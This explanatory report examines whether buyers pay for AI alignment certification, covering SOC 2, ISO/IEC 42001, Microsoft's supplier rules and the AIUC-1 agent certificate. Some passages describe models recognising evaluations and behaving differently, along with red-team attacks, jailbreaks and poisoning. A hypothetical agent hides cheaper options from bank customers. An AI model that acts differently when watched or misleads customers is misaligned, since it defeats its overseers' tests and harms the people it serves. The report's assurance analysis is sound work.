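# Market demand for AI alignment scores and certification

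## What alignment scores and certificates are, and why a buyer might want one

An alignment score is a number or grade that summarises tests of how closely an AI system's behaviour follows a stated set of values. An alignment certificate is a statement by an outside body that a system, or the organisation behind it, meets a published standard for such behaviour. Some companies and researchers want to sell one or both. They reason that businesses would pay more for well-behaved AI if they could identify it, and that the companies that train AI would then compete to supply it. Businesses already pay for outside evidence about a supplier's security and reliability, and for legal protection, but there is much less evidence that they pay for value alignment.

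Value alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour follows a stated set of values or intentions, in both ordinary and unusual situations. The unusual situations matter most. A system that answers a thousand routine questions honestly but misleads a customer when that would close a sale has poor value alignment, even if it behaves well on average.

### One purchase, from the model to the bank

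Suppose a bank, the enterprise buyer, wants an automated agent to answer customers' questions, trace missing payments and refund fees charged in error. It buys the agent from a vendor, a software company that sells the finished product. The vendor pays a developer, the company that trained the agent's language model, for access to the model. The vendor then adds its own instructions, a link to the bank's account records and a cap on refunds.

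The sale also involves other parties. The developer tests its model before release and may also let an evaluator test it, an evaluator being an outside body that tests models or examines safety practices. To reassure banks, the vendor may pay a certification body to examine its agent or its company. An accreditor vouches for the certification body; the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) gives the United Kingdom Accreditation Service as one example. An insurer decides whether to cover the bank or the vendor if the agent gives money away or misinforms a customer, and at what premium. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new and nobody has good data on them.

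So the bank relies on a chain of people it has mostly never met. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company like the vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Some of their contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and would gain from more auditing. Still, it is hard to deny that the vendor's audit depends on the model's, because a vendor that rents a model usually cannot look inside it.

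### Scores, audits, certificates and accreditation

A buyer who confuses these terms may rely on a promise that nobody made. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, distinguishes assessments by who performs them. A first party is the supplier, or a consultant under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as the bank does. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product. The term "certification" applies only to a third party's statement, while a supplier's own statement is called a "declaration". A developer that publishes its own alignment score is therefore making a first-party claim, even if it hired outsiders to run the tests under its direction.

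| | What it states | Who answers for it | In the bank's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How a system did on particular tests, with no pass mark unless someone sets one | Whoever ran the tests | The model answered honestly in 94 of 100 test conversations |
| Audit | How far a system or company meets set criteria, with findings | The auditor | The vendor logs every refund but reviews few of them |
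| Certificate | That a system or organisation meets a published standard | The certification body | The agent meets the standard |
| Accreditation | That a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial | The accreditation body | The certifier is fit to certify agents of this kind |

All four are forms of assurance, meaning evidence about a system or supplier that someone else can rely on. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) gives the usual reason for using third parties, which is to prevent conflicts of interest.

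According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. If a bank's certified agent refunds the wrong people, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but the bank has to recover its money through its contract or an insurance policy. At least one certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1, is linked to insurance.

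### What a certificate can cover

The word "certified" on a web page could refer to quite different things. One is the company's processes, such as who approves a release, who records incidents and who is responsible when something breaks. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an organisation's AI management system, covers these processes, and SOC 2, an accountant's report on security and related controls, mostly does too. Certification has long been used for this kind of work. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, names two management-system standards, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, as the ones people most often associate with certification.

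A certificate could instead cover the product's behaviour. A tester might try a thousand times to make the bank's agent reveal another customer's balance and count how often it does. Or the certificate could cover the values the underlying model acts on, which are the hardest to certify. Suppose a customer asks whether to take out an overdraft, the vendor's instructions favour selling overdrafts, and a cheaper option exists. If no rule covers this situation, the agent's answer depends partly on how the model weighs honesty against its instructions.

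Before anyone can certify that, someone has to write down which values count, and the bank, its customers and the developer may disagree. The Certification Working Group found that early AI governance standards either deliberately left "responsible" undefined or defined it in detail that might not match what governments and societies want. It wanted governments to settle the objectives first.

Evidence about processes does not settle the other two matters, because a vendor can keep excellent records of an agent that treats customers badly. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten instruments of AI governance. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance but gave it no credit for impact. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The ratings are the group's own judgements from desk research, and the group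 advocates a new kind of certification to fill that gap.

A good result for the model does not carry over to the agent either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (instructions, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, including users and human oversight. It compares two hypothetical medical advice systems that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model first ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies. The systems behave differently, but testing the model alone could not reveal the difference.

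A certifier would have to examine the bank's agent as the vendor assembled it, rather than approve the scaffolding separately, because the scaffolding's effect can depend on the model. In the same paper's test of three leading models, instructions meant to help users verify answers raised one model's result to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. The certifier would probably have to examine the agent again when the developer swaps the model.

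### Why the bank cannot check for itself

The bank's staff can compare the fees the agent quotes with the price list and read a sample of conversations, and customers will complain about obvious mistakes. The agent's values are harder to check because the situations that reveal them are rare, and the most useful evidence (how the developer trained the model and what its internal tests found) is confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that public information seldom shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Even a sound conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks as the system changes.

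The bank could also stage difficult situations and watch how the model behaves. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, alignment evaluations depend on simulations realistic enough for a model's behaviour to indicate what it would do in similar real situations. That behaviour may not be a reliable guide if the model can recognise the simulation, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can skew results in either direction: a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in the simulation has consequences.

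This is already a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The classifier scored above 0.7 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same paper describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The developer's own *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model that never mentions a test may still have noticed it. A bank's purchasing department is unlikely to handle this problem better than professional evaluators do.

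### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. It uses the example of second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so both sell at one price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality then drops, the price falls, and more owners of the better cars decide not to sell.

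In the extreme case, nothing sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. Akerlof supposes that car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality below p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only 0.75p to buyers, so they don't buy.

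Brundage and colleagues expect something similar in AI, with careful developers paying for safety work while careless ones spend less and make similar claims. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that careful developers don't just publish everything because documenting a system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids that risk. Both arguments are based on the structure of the market, and neither paper measures how many careful developers have lost sales this way.

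Suppose half of the customer-service agents on sale are safe and half are unsafe. Banks value a safe agent at 100 and an unsafe one at 60. A safe agent costs 85 to supply, and an unsafe one costs less than 60. Banks can't tell which agents are safe, so they pay the average value, 80. Suppliers of safe agents then lose 5 on each sale, so they leave the market. Only unsafe agents remain, and the price falls to 60, even though banks would have paid 100 for a safe agent that cost 85 to supply.

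If more than five in eight agents were safe, the average value would exceed 85 and the safe suppliers would stay in the market without any certificate. Akerlof also lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Instead of requiring a certificate, the bank could insist that the vendor pay for any losses, or buy only agents built on a famous developer's model.

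### When a certificate is worth believing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when buyers can learn something from a credential that is expensive or difficult to get. In the paper, the buyers are employers, who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Education helps employers identify the more productive applicants only if those applicants can get it with less money or effort than others. Otherwise, all applicants face the same incentive and make the same choice, so employers can't use education to distinguish between them.

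In his numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Education level y costs the first group y and the second y/2. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. A requirement near 2 sorts workers no better than one just above 1, but it costs the productive workers more. An elaborate certificate could waste money in the same way.

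Now put a certificate into the market for bank agents, and let it cost a safe supplier 10. The supplier's total cost rises to 95, a certified agent sells for 100, and the safe supplier comes back with a profit of 5. An unsafe supplier sees the same price. By passing, it would sell for 100 instead of 60, so it will pay anything up to 40 to pass. The certificate works only if passing costs an unsafe supplier more than 40. Below that, unsafe suppliers get certified too, a certified agent is worth 80 on average, and the safe suppliers, now out of pocket by 15 per sale, leave again. (If the cheapest way to pass is to make the agent safe, so much the better for the bank.)

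The test needn't be perfect, but it can wrongly pass only a small share of unsafe agents. Suppose unsafe suppliers can all enter cheaply and one in three passes by luck. Three-quarters of certified agents are then safe, and banks will pay 90 for one, which is less than the 95 a safe supplier needs. With these numbers, safe suppliers will sell only if the test wrongly passes no more than one unsafe agent in seven.

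People do respond to imperfect labels, at least in an experimental version of this market. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues had 330 online participants judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of them bad. Each correct decision earned 30 coins. Some participants saw an accuracy label, which a third of the bad systems also carried. When three of the ten systems were bad, the label raised earnings by about 36 coins per set of ten decisions. The gain was about 24 coins with six bad systems and statistically indistinguishable from zero with nine.

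The label helped people choose better systems but did not make them use AI more often. Even participants who could identify with certainty a good system, which was right 90% of the time, handed over only 58% of their decisions. Certificates may therefore not expand the market by themselves. The experiment also held the price fixed and left values out of its definition of quality, so it cannot show what a bank would pay for an aligned agent.

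### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that banks value a safe agent 40 more than an unsafe one. In a real purchase, that difference is the buyer's willingness to pay, the most they would pay for the safer agent over the other. For value alignment, it might be large or close to zero. In 2024, the Certification Working Group named limited market demand as one of the gaps holding back AI certification.

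The safe supplier in the example gained from certification because it had 15 to spend on proving it was safe and kept 5. A real developer has to recover the cost of outside evaluation through higher prices, extra sales, cheaper insurance or fewer accidents, and some of that benefit may go to the vendor instead.

The certificate's value also depends on how much it costs to fake. If an unsafe supplier can raise its score for less than the certificate brings in, banks will be paying for a label that safe and unsafe agents both carry.

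## How companies check AI suppliers today

Large organisations checked software suppliers long before they bought AI agents, and several have added AI to their existing procedures. The bank in the earlier example would follow roughly the steps below, though buyers merge or skip some when little is at stake.

| Step | Evidence the buyer gets | Who usually pays | What it reveals about the model's values |
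|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the risk | Its own description of the use | Buyer | Nothing, but it decides how closely anyone looks |
| Send a questionnaire | The vendor's answers | Vendor, in staff time | A little, mostly about bias |
| Ask for certificates | SOC 2 report, ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vendor | Almost nothing |
| Read the system card | The developer's test results | Developer | Something, about the model on its own |
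| Test the agent | Results from the product itself | Buyer | As much as the buyer chooses to test |
| Negotiate the contract | Promises and remedies | Both, in legal fees | Nothing, unless the parties write values in |
| Monitor | Logs, complaints, renewed certificates | Both | Something, after the damage |

Microsoft publishes its rules for suppliers, including those that sell it AI systems, so outsiders can see in detail what one very large buyer asks for.

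### Rating the risk and sending the questionnaire

The buyer first decides how much checking a purchase needs. With FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment* (2024), a template from an association of financial firms, a bank rates its intended use against its appetite for risk. The result is a Level 1, 2 or 3 plan, which determines the questions the vendor receives. A bank would presumably ask more questions about an agent that can refund money than about one that summarises internal memos.

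Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) sorts suppliers mainly by how confidential the data they process is, where they process it and in what role. Suppliers of AI systems face extra requirements regardless of the data. Microsoft's October 2024 rules defined a "sensitive use" of AI as one that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, or injure them. Schellman, a firm that sells assessments under these rules, reports in its guide *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) that Microsoft has since deleted the references to sensitive uses from four of its AI requirements.

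Next, companies send the supplier a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers a ready-made one for AI with 320 questions. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the 247 control objectives behind it. Thirteen of them, about 5%, are in a section on model security, which covers threats such as poisoned training data and theft of the model. Other sections touch on values. Tripwire's *CSA AI Controls Matrix* mentions bias checks, ethics committees and assessments of ethical impact. But a supplier can truthfully answer that it has an ethics committee even if its AI agent treats customers badly.

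Universities also have a shared questionnaire, called HECVAT. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced new and updated questions on AI and privacy. The University of Massachusetts system requires every supplier of an AI product to complete the questionnaire, and describes it as a security evaluation tool that helps show how AI products handle data.

*Third-Party AI Risk Questionnaire* (2026), from a site that sells templates, lists four things that standard questionnaires miss: bias in training data, hallucination rates (how often a model states falsehoods as fact), monitoring for declining performance, and notice of model changes. Torossian (2026) writes in *What Procurement Asks AI Vendors Now* that buyers already ask for hallucination rates and independent bias audits. That article is public-relations advice and is not based on a survey.

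Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) contains 63 requirements for suppliers, including 18 on security and 13 on AI systems. In the full wording that Microsoft (2026) gives suppliers, eight of the 13 concern what an AI system does in use and how the supplier responds. For example, a supplier must record hallucinations and reported abuse, and state acceptable error rates for each intended use. It must also document its defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

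Values get much less space. Three requirements oblige suppliers to consider bias when they assess risk, put someone in charge of ethical concerns and bias, and avoid prohibited uses of AI. None of them covers how a model behaves when honesty to a customer conflicts with its instructions.

The 2026 revision of Microsoft's supplier requirements removed some of those closest to alignment. Schellman reports that suppliers no longer have to attack their own systems before deployment to find weaknesses, or disclose which demographic and marginalised groups a system might serve badly. Microsoft also dropped the requirement to run a responsible AI programme, though Schellman thinks this mainly removed duplication, because Microsoft still expects the programme's documents as evidence elsewhere. The revision also extended independent checks to companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that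 build them.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The bank then asks for certificates, and the vendor will probably send a SOC 2 report. A licensed accounting firm writes it under standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The firm examines the vendor's controls, which are routines that prevent or catch problems, such as a rule that two employees must approve any change to the agent's refund cap. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* lists the subjects these controls can address: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others.

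In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. To check the refund-cap rule, the auditor might pick 25 changes from the year and look for two approvals on each. Either report gives the bank the vendor's description of its system and the auditor's opinion. A Type 2 report also includes the tests and their results. Vendors usually commission a new report each year.

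Processing integrity comes closest to covering behaviour. It concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation. An auditor could check that approved refunds reached the right accounts, but the criterion doesn't cover whether the agent should have mentioned a cheaper alternative to an overdraft. In *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, the accounting firm LBMC says outside auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around generative AI, but not on what it produces. Linford & Co, another audit firm, expects that auditors may have to work around the AI because nobody can trace its reasoning. The firms' reluctance is more believable because both would gain from selling assurance on AI output.

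The report may also leave out the model, because SOC 2 reports usually exclude the company that supplies it, according to the security firm RedOps Cyber Intelligence. The bank would then have good evidence about the vendor's passwords and backups but none about the model's developer.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation. To get the certificate, a company has to set an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. A certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own system. Like other ISO management-system certificates, the certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between. The certificate names the company and the activities covered, and states that the management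 system meets the standard. It gives the bank far less detail than a SOC 2 report because it doesn't list any tests.

Microsoft accepts this certificate as one of two ways for an AI supplier to satisfy the independent check. The other is an assessment against the 13 AI requirements, in which an assessor verifies the supplier's own answers. The supplier pays for the assessment, and Microsoft says only that the cost varies with the scale and scope of the work. The supplier may submit the assessor's letter only once no failures remain.

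Orloff writes for A-LIGN, which sells ISO 42001 audits, but he acknowledges in *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* that the standard will not detect an agent that contacts systems it has no permission to use, or a vendor that quietly swaps its language model for a cheaper one.

### How a vendor can hold both and sell a bad agent

The bank's vendor could satisfy both the accountant and the certification body even if its agent sold overdrafts to 30 of every 100 customers who had a cheaper option. Suppose the vendor encrypts its data, reviews staff access every quarter and logs every refund. The accountant would correctly find that the security controls worked. The vendor's risk assessment might also note that the agent may recommend overdrafts to people who don't need them, with a named manager who reviews that risk each year and accepts it because overdraft complaints are rare.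 The certification body would then correctly find a documented risk with an owner and a decision.

The bank could learn something about values from the same two examinations if the vendor had set itself a stricter rule. If the vendor's policy required the agent to mention cheaper options, and its staff tested this every month, an auditor could check that the tests took place and that someone acted on failures. But the vendor decides whether to have that rule, and it has little reason to propose a criterion that its agent would fail. In *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a preliminary stage of "scope negotiation", in which the vendor works out which risks it wants to address. This helps determine the criteria for the examination.

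### The proposed SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA wants to bring AI further into SOC 2. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes a draft from October 2026 that reorganises the criteria and adds guidance on seven AI subjects:

- how a company governs its use of AI
- how it monitors its models
- prompts written to manipulate a model
- deliberate corruption ("poisoning") of data
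- whether it tells people that AI produced an output
- how it looks after the data used for training
- the risks of letting a system make decisions automatically

The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and firms may adopt them earlier.

Prompt manipulation and data poisoning are attacks, so they fit easily into a security examination. Model monitoring and automated decisions have more to do with how a model behaves, and an auditor examining them might at least ask whether the vendor measures how its agent treats customers. However, the additions are "points of focus", which illustrate what a criterion involves. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that under the existing guidance, a company's controls don't have to address every point.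 Unless the AICPA changes that, a vendor could get a clean opinion while doing little about some of the new AI points.

O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA is also revising the rules for how a vendor describes its system. This separate proposal may matter as much to the bank, because the description sets the boundary of the examination. If the description omits the AI feature, the examination won't cover it, regardless of any points of focus on AI.

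### System cards and the buyer's own tests

A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model, what the model can do and what problems remain. It costs the bank nothing and is the document in a purchase most likely to discuss deception or harmful advice directly. But the developer writes it, and it describes the model without the vendor's instructions, tools and refund cap. *A new frontier* notes that AI developers rarely give outsiders access to examine their software, so the bank can seldom send someone to check the card.

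Testing the assembled agent avoids part of this problem. The bank could write 50 conversations in which a customer asks about an overdraft and a cheaper option exists, run them through the agent and count how often it mentions the cheaper option. Or it could hire a red team, testers who look for a system's weak points. A security red team will mostly try to extract account data or trigger unauthorised refunds, so the bank has to ask specifically for honesty tests.

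The bank pays for all this, and every other bank considering the same agent pays for its own tests. If forty banks each spend 20,000 on similar tests, together they spend 800,000 to learn much the same thing. A shared score could save most of that money, provided the banks agree on what to test and use the agent in similar ways.

### Contract terms and monitoring

A company's contract with its AI supplier settles who pays when the agent does something wrong. Microsoft requires signed agreements with AI suppliers to specify liability, data processing, confidentiality, intellectual property and incident response. The supplier's incident plan must state how long it would take to switch off a faulty feature or restore the whole system. Suppliers must also provide supporting documents on request, but this requirement doesn't give Microsoft a right to test the model.

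A supplier must tell Microsoft when it adds a use, changes a function, moves the product to a new release stage or learns something new about its accuracy or safety, but the list doesn't include replacing the underlying model. A supplier might conclude that a new model performing the same functions needs no notice until someone measures a difference, even though the change could affect how the agent treats a customer in an unusual situation. The bank would be better protected if its contract required notice of model changes and gave it the right to repeat its tests.

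Another of Microsoft's terms could cover an AI system's values without mentioning them. If a supplier finds that its system is unfit for a stated use, it must remove that use from its customer materials, tell current customers, and either fix the problem or stop using the system. A bank could define the use as "advising customers on overdrafts, including cheaper alternatives". If the bank then caught the agent hiding those alternatives, it would have grounds to tell the vendor that the agent was unfit for its stated use.

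Abrigo's *AI governance vendor questionnaire*, a checklist for financial institutions, covers both the choice of supplier and the system's performance after installation. Microsoft expects AI suppliers to monitor their systems continuously and renew their compliance every year. But this monitoring can take months to detect a rare failure. Suppose a bank's AI agent seriously misleads the customer in one conversation in a thousand, and the bank reads 200 randomly chosen conversations a month. The bank has about an 18% chance of seeing a case in a given month and about a 91% chance over a year, assuming the reader recognises it. Over that year, an agent handling 50,000 conversations a month would mislead about 600 customers.

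### Whether alignment could spread as SOC 2 did

No general law made software companies buy SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* says accountants began issuing SOC reports in 2011 and calls them a "badge of trust". The magazine belongs to the AICPA, whose members sell the reports, but Microsoft's rules show that at least one buyer wants them. ControlForge's *SOC 2*, a practitioners' guide, notes that the framework carries no penalties, so a vendor with a bad audit opinion faces only commercial and contractual consequences.

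Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's compliance status before letting an engagement go ahead, and a SOC 2 report can count towards the security requirements. A vendor with a hundred customers would rather buy one report than answer a hundred sets of security questions. Asking for a report costs each customer almost nothing, because the vendor pays the auditor. As more vendors get reports, those without one start to look suspicious, and buyers can insist on a report without losing much choice.

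This makes SOC 2 weaker evidence of willingness to pay than its popularity suggests. Vendors evidently pay to avoid losing sales. Nobody can tell from that how much extra a buyer would give for the more secure of two products, especially once nearly every vendor has a report. (The AICPA is also worried about firms that issue near-identical reports for different clients, as Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes.)

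Orloff predicts that ISO/IEC 42001 will become a standard requirement within two years. He cites a survey in which four out of five organisations said customers ask them about their AI risk management. The forecast comes from a seller, and the survey doesn't show that organisations lose sales without the certificate. Orloff also says that prospective customers currently accept the answer that certification is "on our roadmap", so they are unlikely to require it already. Microsoft's acceptance of the certificate is better evidence, because it gives AI suppliers a practical reason to get one.

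Microsoft also shows how fast a large buyer can create demand. It introduced its AI section in the 2024 version of its rules, and by March 2026 it wanted independent assurance from every AI supplier. It could add an honesty requirement in the same way, and thousands of smaller buyers might copy it.

Alignment certification would be harder to spread than SOC 2, though. SOC 2 gives every auditor the same published criteria, but Robert Seamans of New York University, interviewed in *A new frontier*, thinks that what to test against is still the open issue for AI. Accounting firms will sign opinions on controls but are wary of signing them on AI output. A report on access controls also stays useful for months, while a new model or new instructions can make a behavioural test result obsolete overnight.

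Buyers also have less interest in an agent's honesty than in a vendor's security. A data breach costs the bank money and embarrasses it, but an agent that oversells overdrafts may earn the bank money for years before customers or regulators object. Buyers in that position have little reason to demand a certificate of honesty, even a cheap and accurate one, and much more reason to ask about errors that cost them money directly, such as wrong refunds and leaked balances. Companies that want to sell certificates for AI agents have also started with these errors. In October 2026, the AICPA partnered with the company behind AIUC-1, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

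## Certificates for AI agents and the insurance attached to them

AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying a particular AI agent, rather than the organisation behind it, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, writes the standard, tests agents against it and issues the certificates. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification. Investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic.

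The bank in the earlier example could ask its vendor for this certificate alongside a SOC 2 report. The bank would learn more about the agent from the certificate, because AIUC attacks the working product and records what happens.

### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the full text to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* contains 51 requirements in six domains.

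| Domain | Requirements | Example | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another | Data |
| Security | 10 | Withstand prompts written to manipulate the agent | Security |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent biased, deceptive or offensive output | Behaviour |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts and unauthorised actions | Behaviour |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of model | Company processes |
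| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons | Misuse |

Each requirement breaks down into controls, the specific measures a company takes to meet it. There are 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, which Jack Limebear wrote for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. The set that applies depends on what the agent can do, so an agent that speaks to customers must meet voice requirements that don't apply to a text-only one.

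AIUC's example for the Financial Stability Board is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that the system records every action. A tester then tries to push the agent past those limits. Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional control.

AIUC also has several other optional requirements that would matter to a buyer worried about values: flagging high-risk output for human review, monitoring the agent across risk categories, letting users interrupt it, and having a documented transparency policy.

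### Which requirements concern values

Eighteen of the 51 requirements cover data and security. Another 15 cover accountability, mostly by requiring plans, records and named managers. The safety domain comes closest to value alignment. It requires the vendor to prevent harmful output, including deception, bias and high-risk advice, and to have outside experts test for it at least every three months.

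If the bank's agent told a customer that no cheaper alternative to an overdraft existed, a tester should count that as deception. An agent that never mentioned the alternative would be a harder case, but the bank could use another part of the standard, which requires the vendor to write a risk taxonomy listing the harmful things its agent might do and the severity of each. Outside experts must test any additional high-risk output on that list every quarter. The bank could insist that the vendor add "recommends an overdraft without mentioning a cheaper option" to the list.

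AIUC-1 has room for a test of values, which SOC 2 largely lacks, but the vendor writes the list of what gets tested. A vendor that leaves overdrafts off the list could pass without anyone checking how its agent sells them. The standard names bias as a harm to prevent, but it puts monitoring for discriminatory patterns among the things a company "may" do, a weaker category than "should".

The underlying model gets a lighter check. A vendor must assess its model supplier's data handling, treatment of personal information, security and compliance, but the requirement doesn't mention the model's honesty. For the two society requirements, the main evidence is the developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the vendor can pass along without testing anything itself. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, has written about compliance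 certificates for years. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind the safety and society domains, because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements.

### From first meeting to expiry

The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC first compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then works with the vendor to add whatever is missing. Next it attacks the live product in ways modelled on real incidents, looking for leaked data, invented facts, unsafe actions and harmful output. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the vendor meets the standard.

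Sources disagree about who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment materials, and Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, describes the same division of labour. AIUC's account is probably right, since it runs the scheme. The auditor's role would then be narrower than the bank might assume, because the auditor supplies evidence about controls while AIUC, which wrote the standard, does the testing and makes the final decision.

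AIUC also accredits the auditors. Nobody outside the scheme vouches for them, so "accredited" means only that AIUC approves of the firm. Known audit firms have still joined. BSI, the British standards and certification company, offers the operational controls audit, which covers governance, policies and processes (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba, an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

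A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full audit each year. Zeltser suggests also asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The standard requires the vendor to approve any change of model and test the changed system internally before release. But if the vendor changes models the day after a quarterly test, the new one could serve customers for almost three months before an outsider examines it. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists a change of model first among the events that should make a bank reassess an agent.

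AIUC can also revise the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The compliance vendor Aguardic counted 49 requirements before the July release, and there are now 51. The two additions concern security and suit agents that write software. One requires safeguards against leaking passwords and other credentials through prompts, generated code or logs. The other promotes secure code, for example by checking that a software package exists before the agent recommends it, because attackers can publish malicious packages under names that models tend to invent.

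### Who has bought it, and why

ElevenLabs was the first voice-AI company to get the certificate, and on 11 February it announced that it had also taken out the first live insurance policy based on AIUC-1 for voice agents (ElevenLabs, 2026). Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. ElevenLabs doesn't report how many they failed. Even if they passed every test, the testing could miss rare problems, since an agent that fails once in 1,000 tries has about a 66% chance of passing all 417 tests in a category.

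The company gives commercial reasons. It wants customers to trust agents with important work, and it presents insurance as cover for events such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. In the same announcement, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, names hallucinations, unauthorised actions, leaked data and security flaws as the risks that hold large companies back.

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, followed in March. Schellman audited its agents and related products, which went through more than 2,000 test scenarios. The security chief quoted by UiPath (2026) says the certificate gives customers independent validation that the agents protect their data, stay within approved boundaries and resist attacks. Buyers can look up the certificate in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register (*STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*, 2026).

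In November BlackLine, an accounting-software company, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified an agent that answers enquiries about homes. The agent runs on ElevenLabs' platform, which according to Limebear meets up to 75% of the requirements before a customer starts. Immobiliare.it finished in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests.

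ElevenLabs, UiPath and BlackLine each advertised being the first in its category to get the certificate. A company can make that claim only while few competitors have the certificate, so some of the three may have bought it for publicity that later buyers won't get. ElevenLabs and UiPath also contribute to the standard's technical content, which gives them a stake in its success beyond their own sales. Neither company gave the certificate's price in its announcement.

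Still, these are real purchases of a certificate that includes behavioural tests, which makes them better evidence of demand than survey answers. The stated reasons for buying are security, reliability and insurance. Neither ElevenLabs nor UiPath claims that customers wanted an agent with better values, although a buyer who worries about an agent inventing facts at least wants it to tell the truth.

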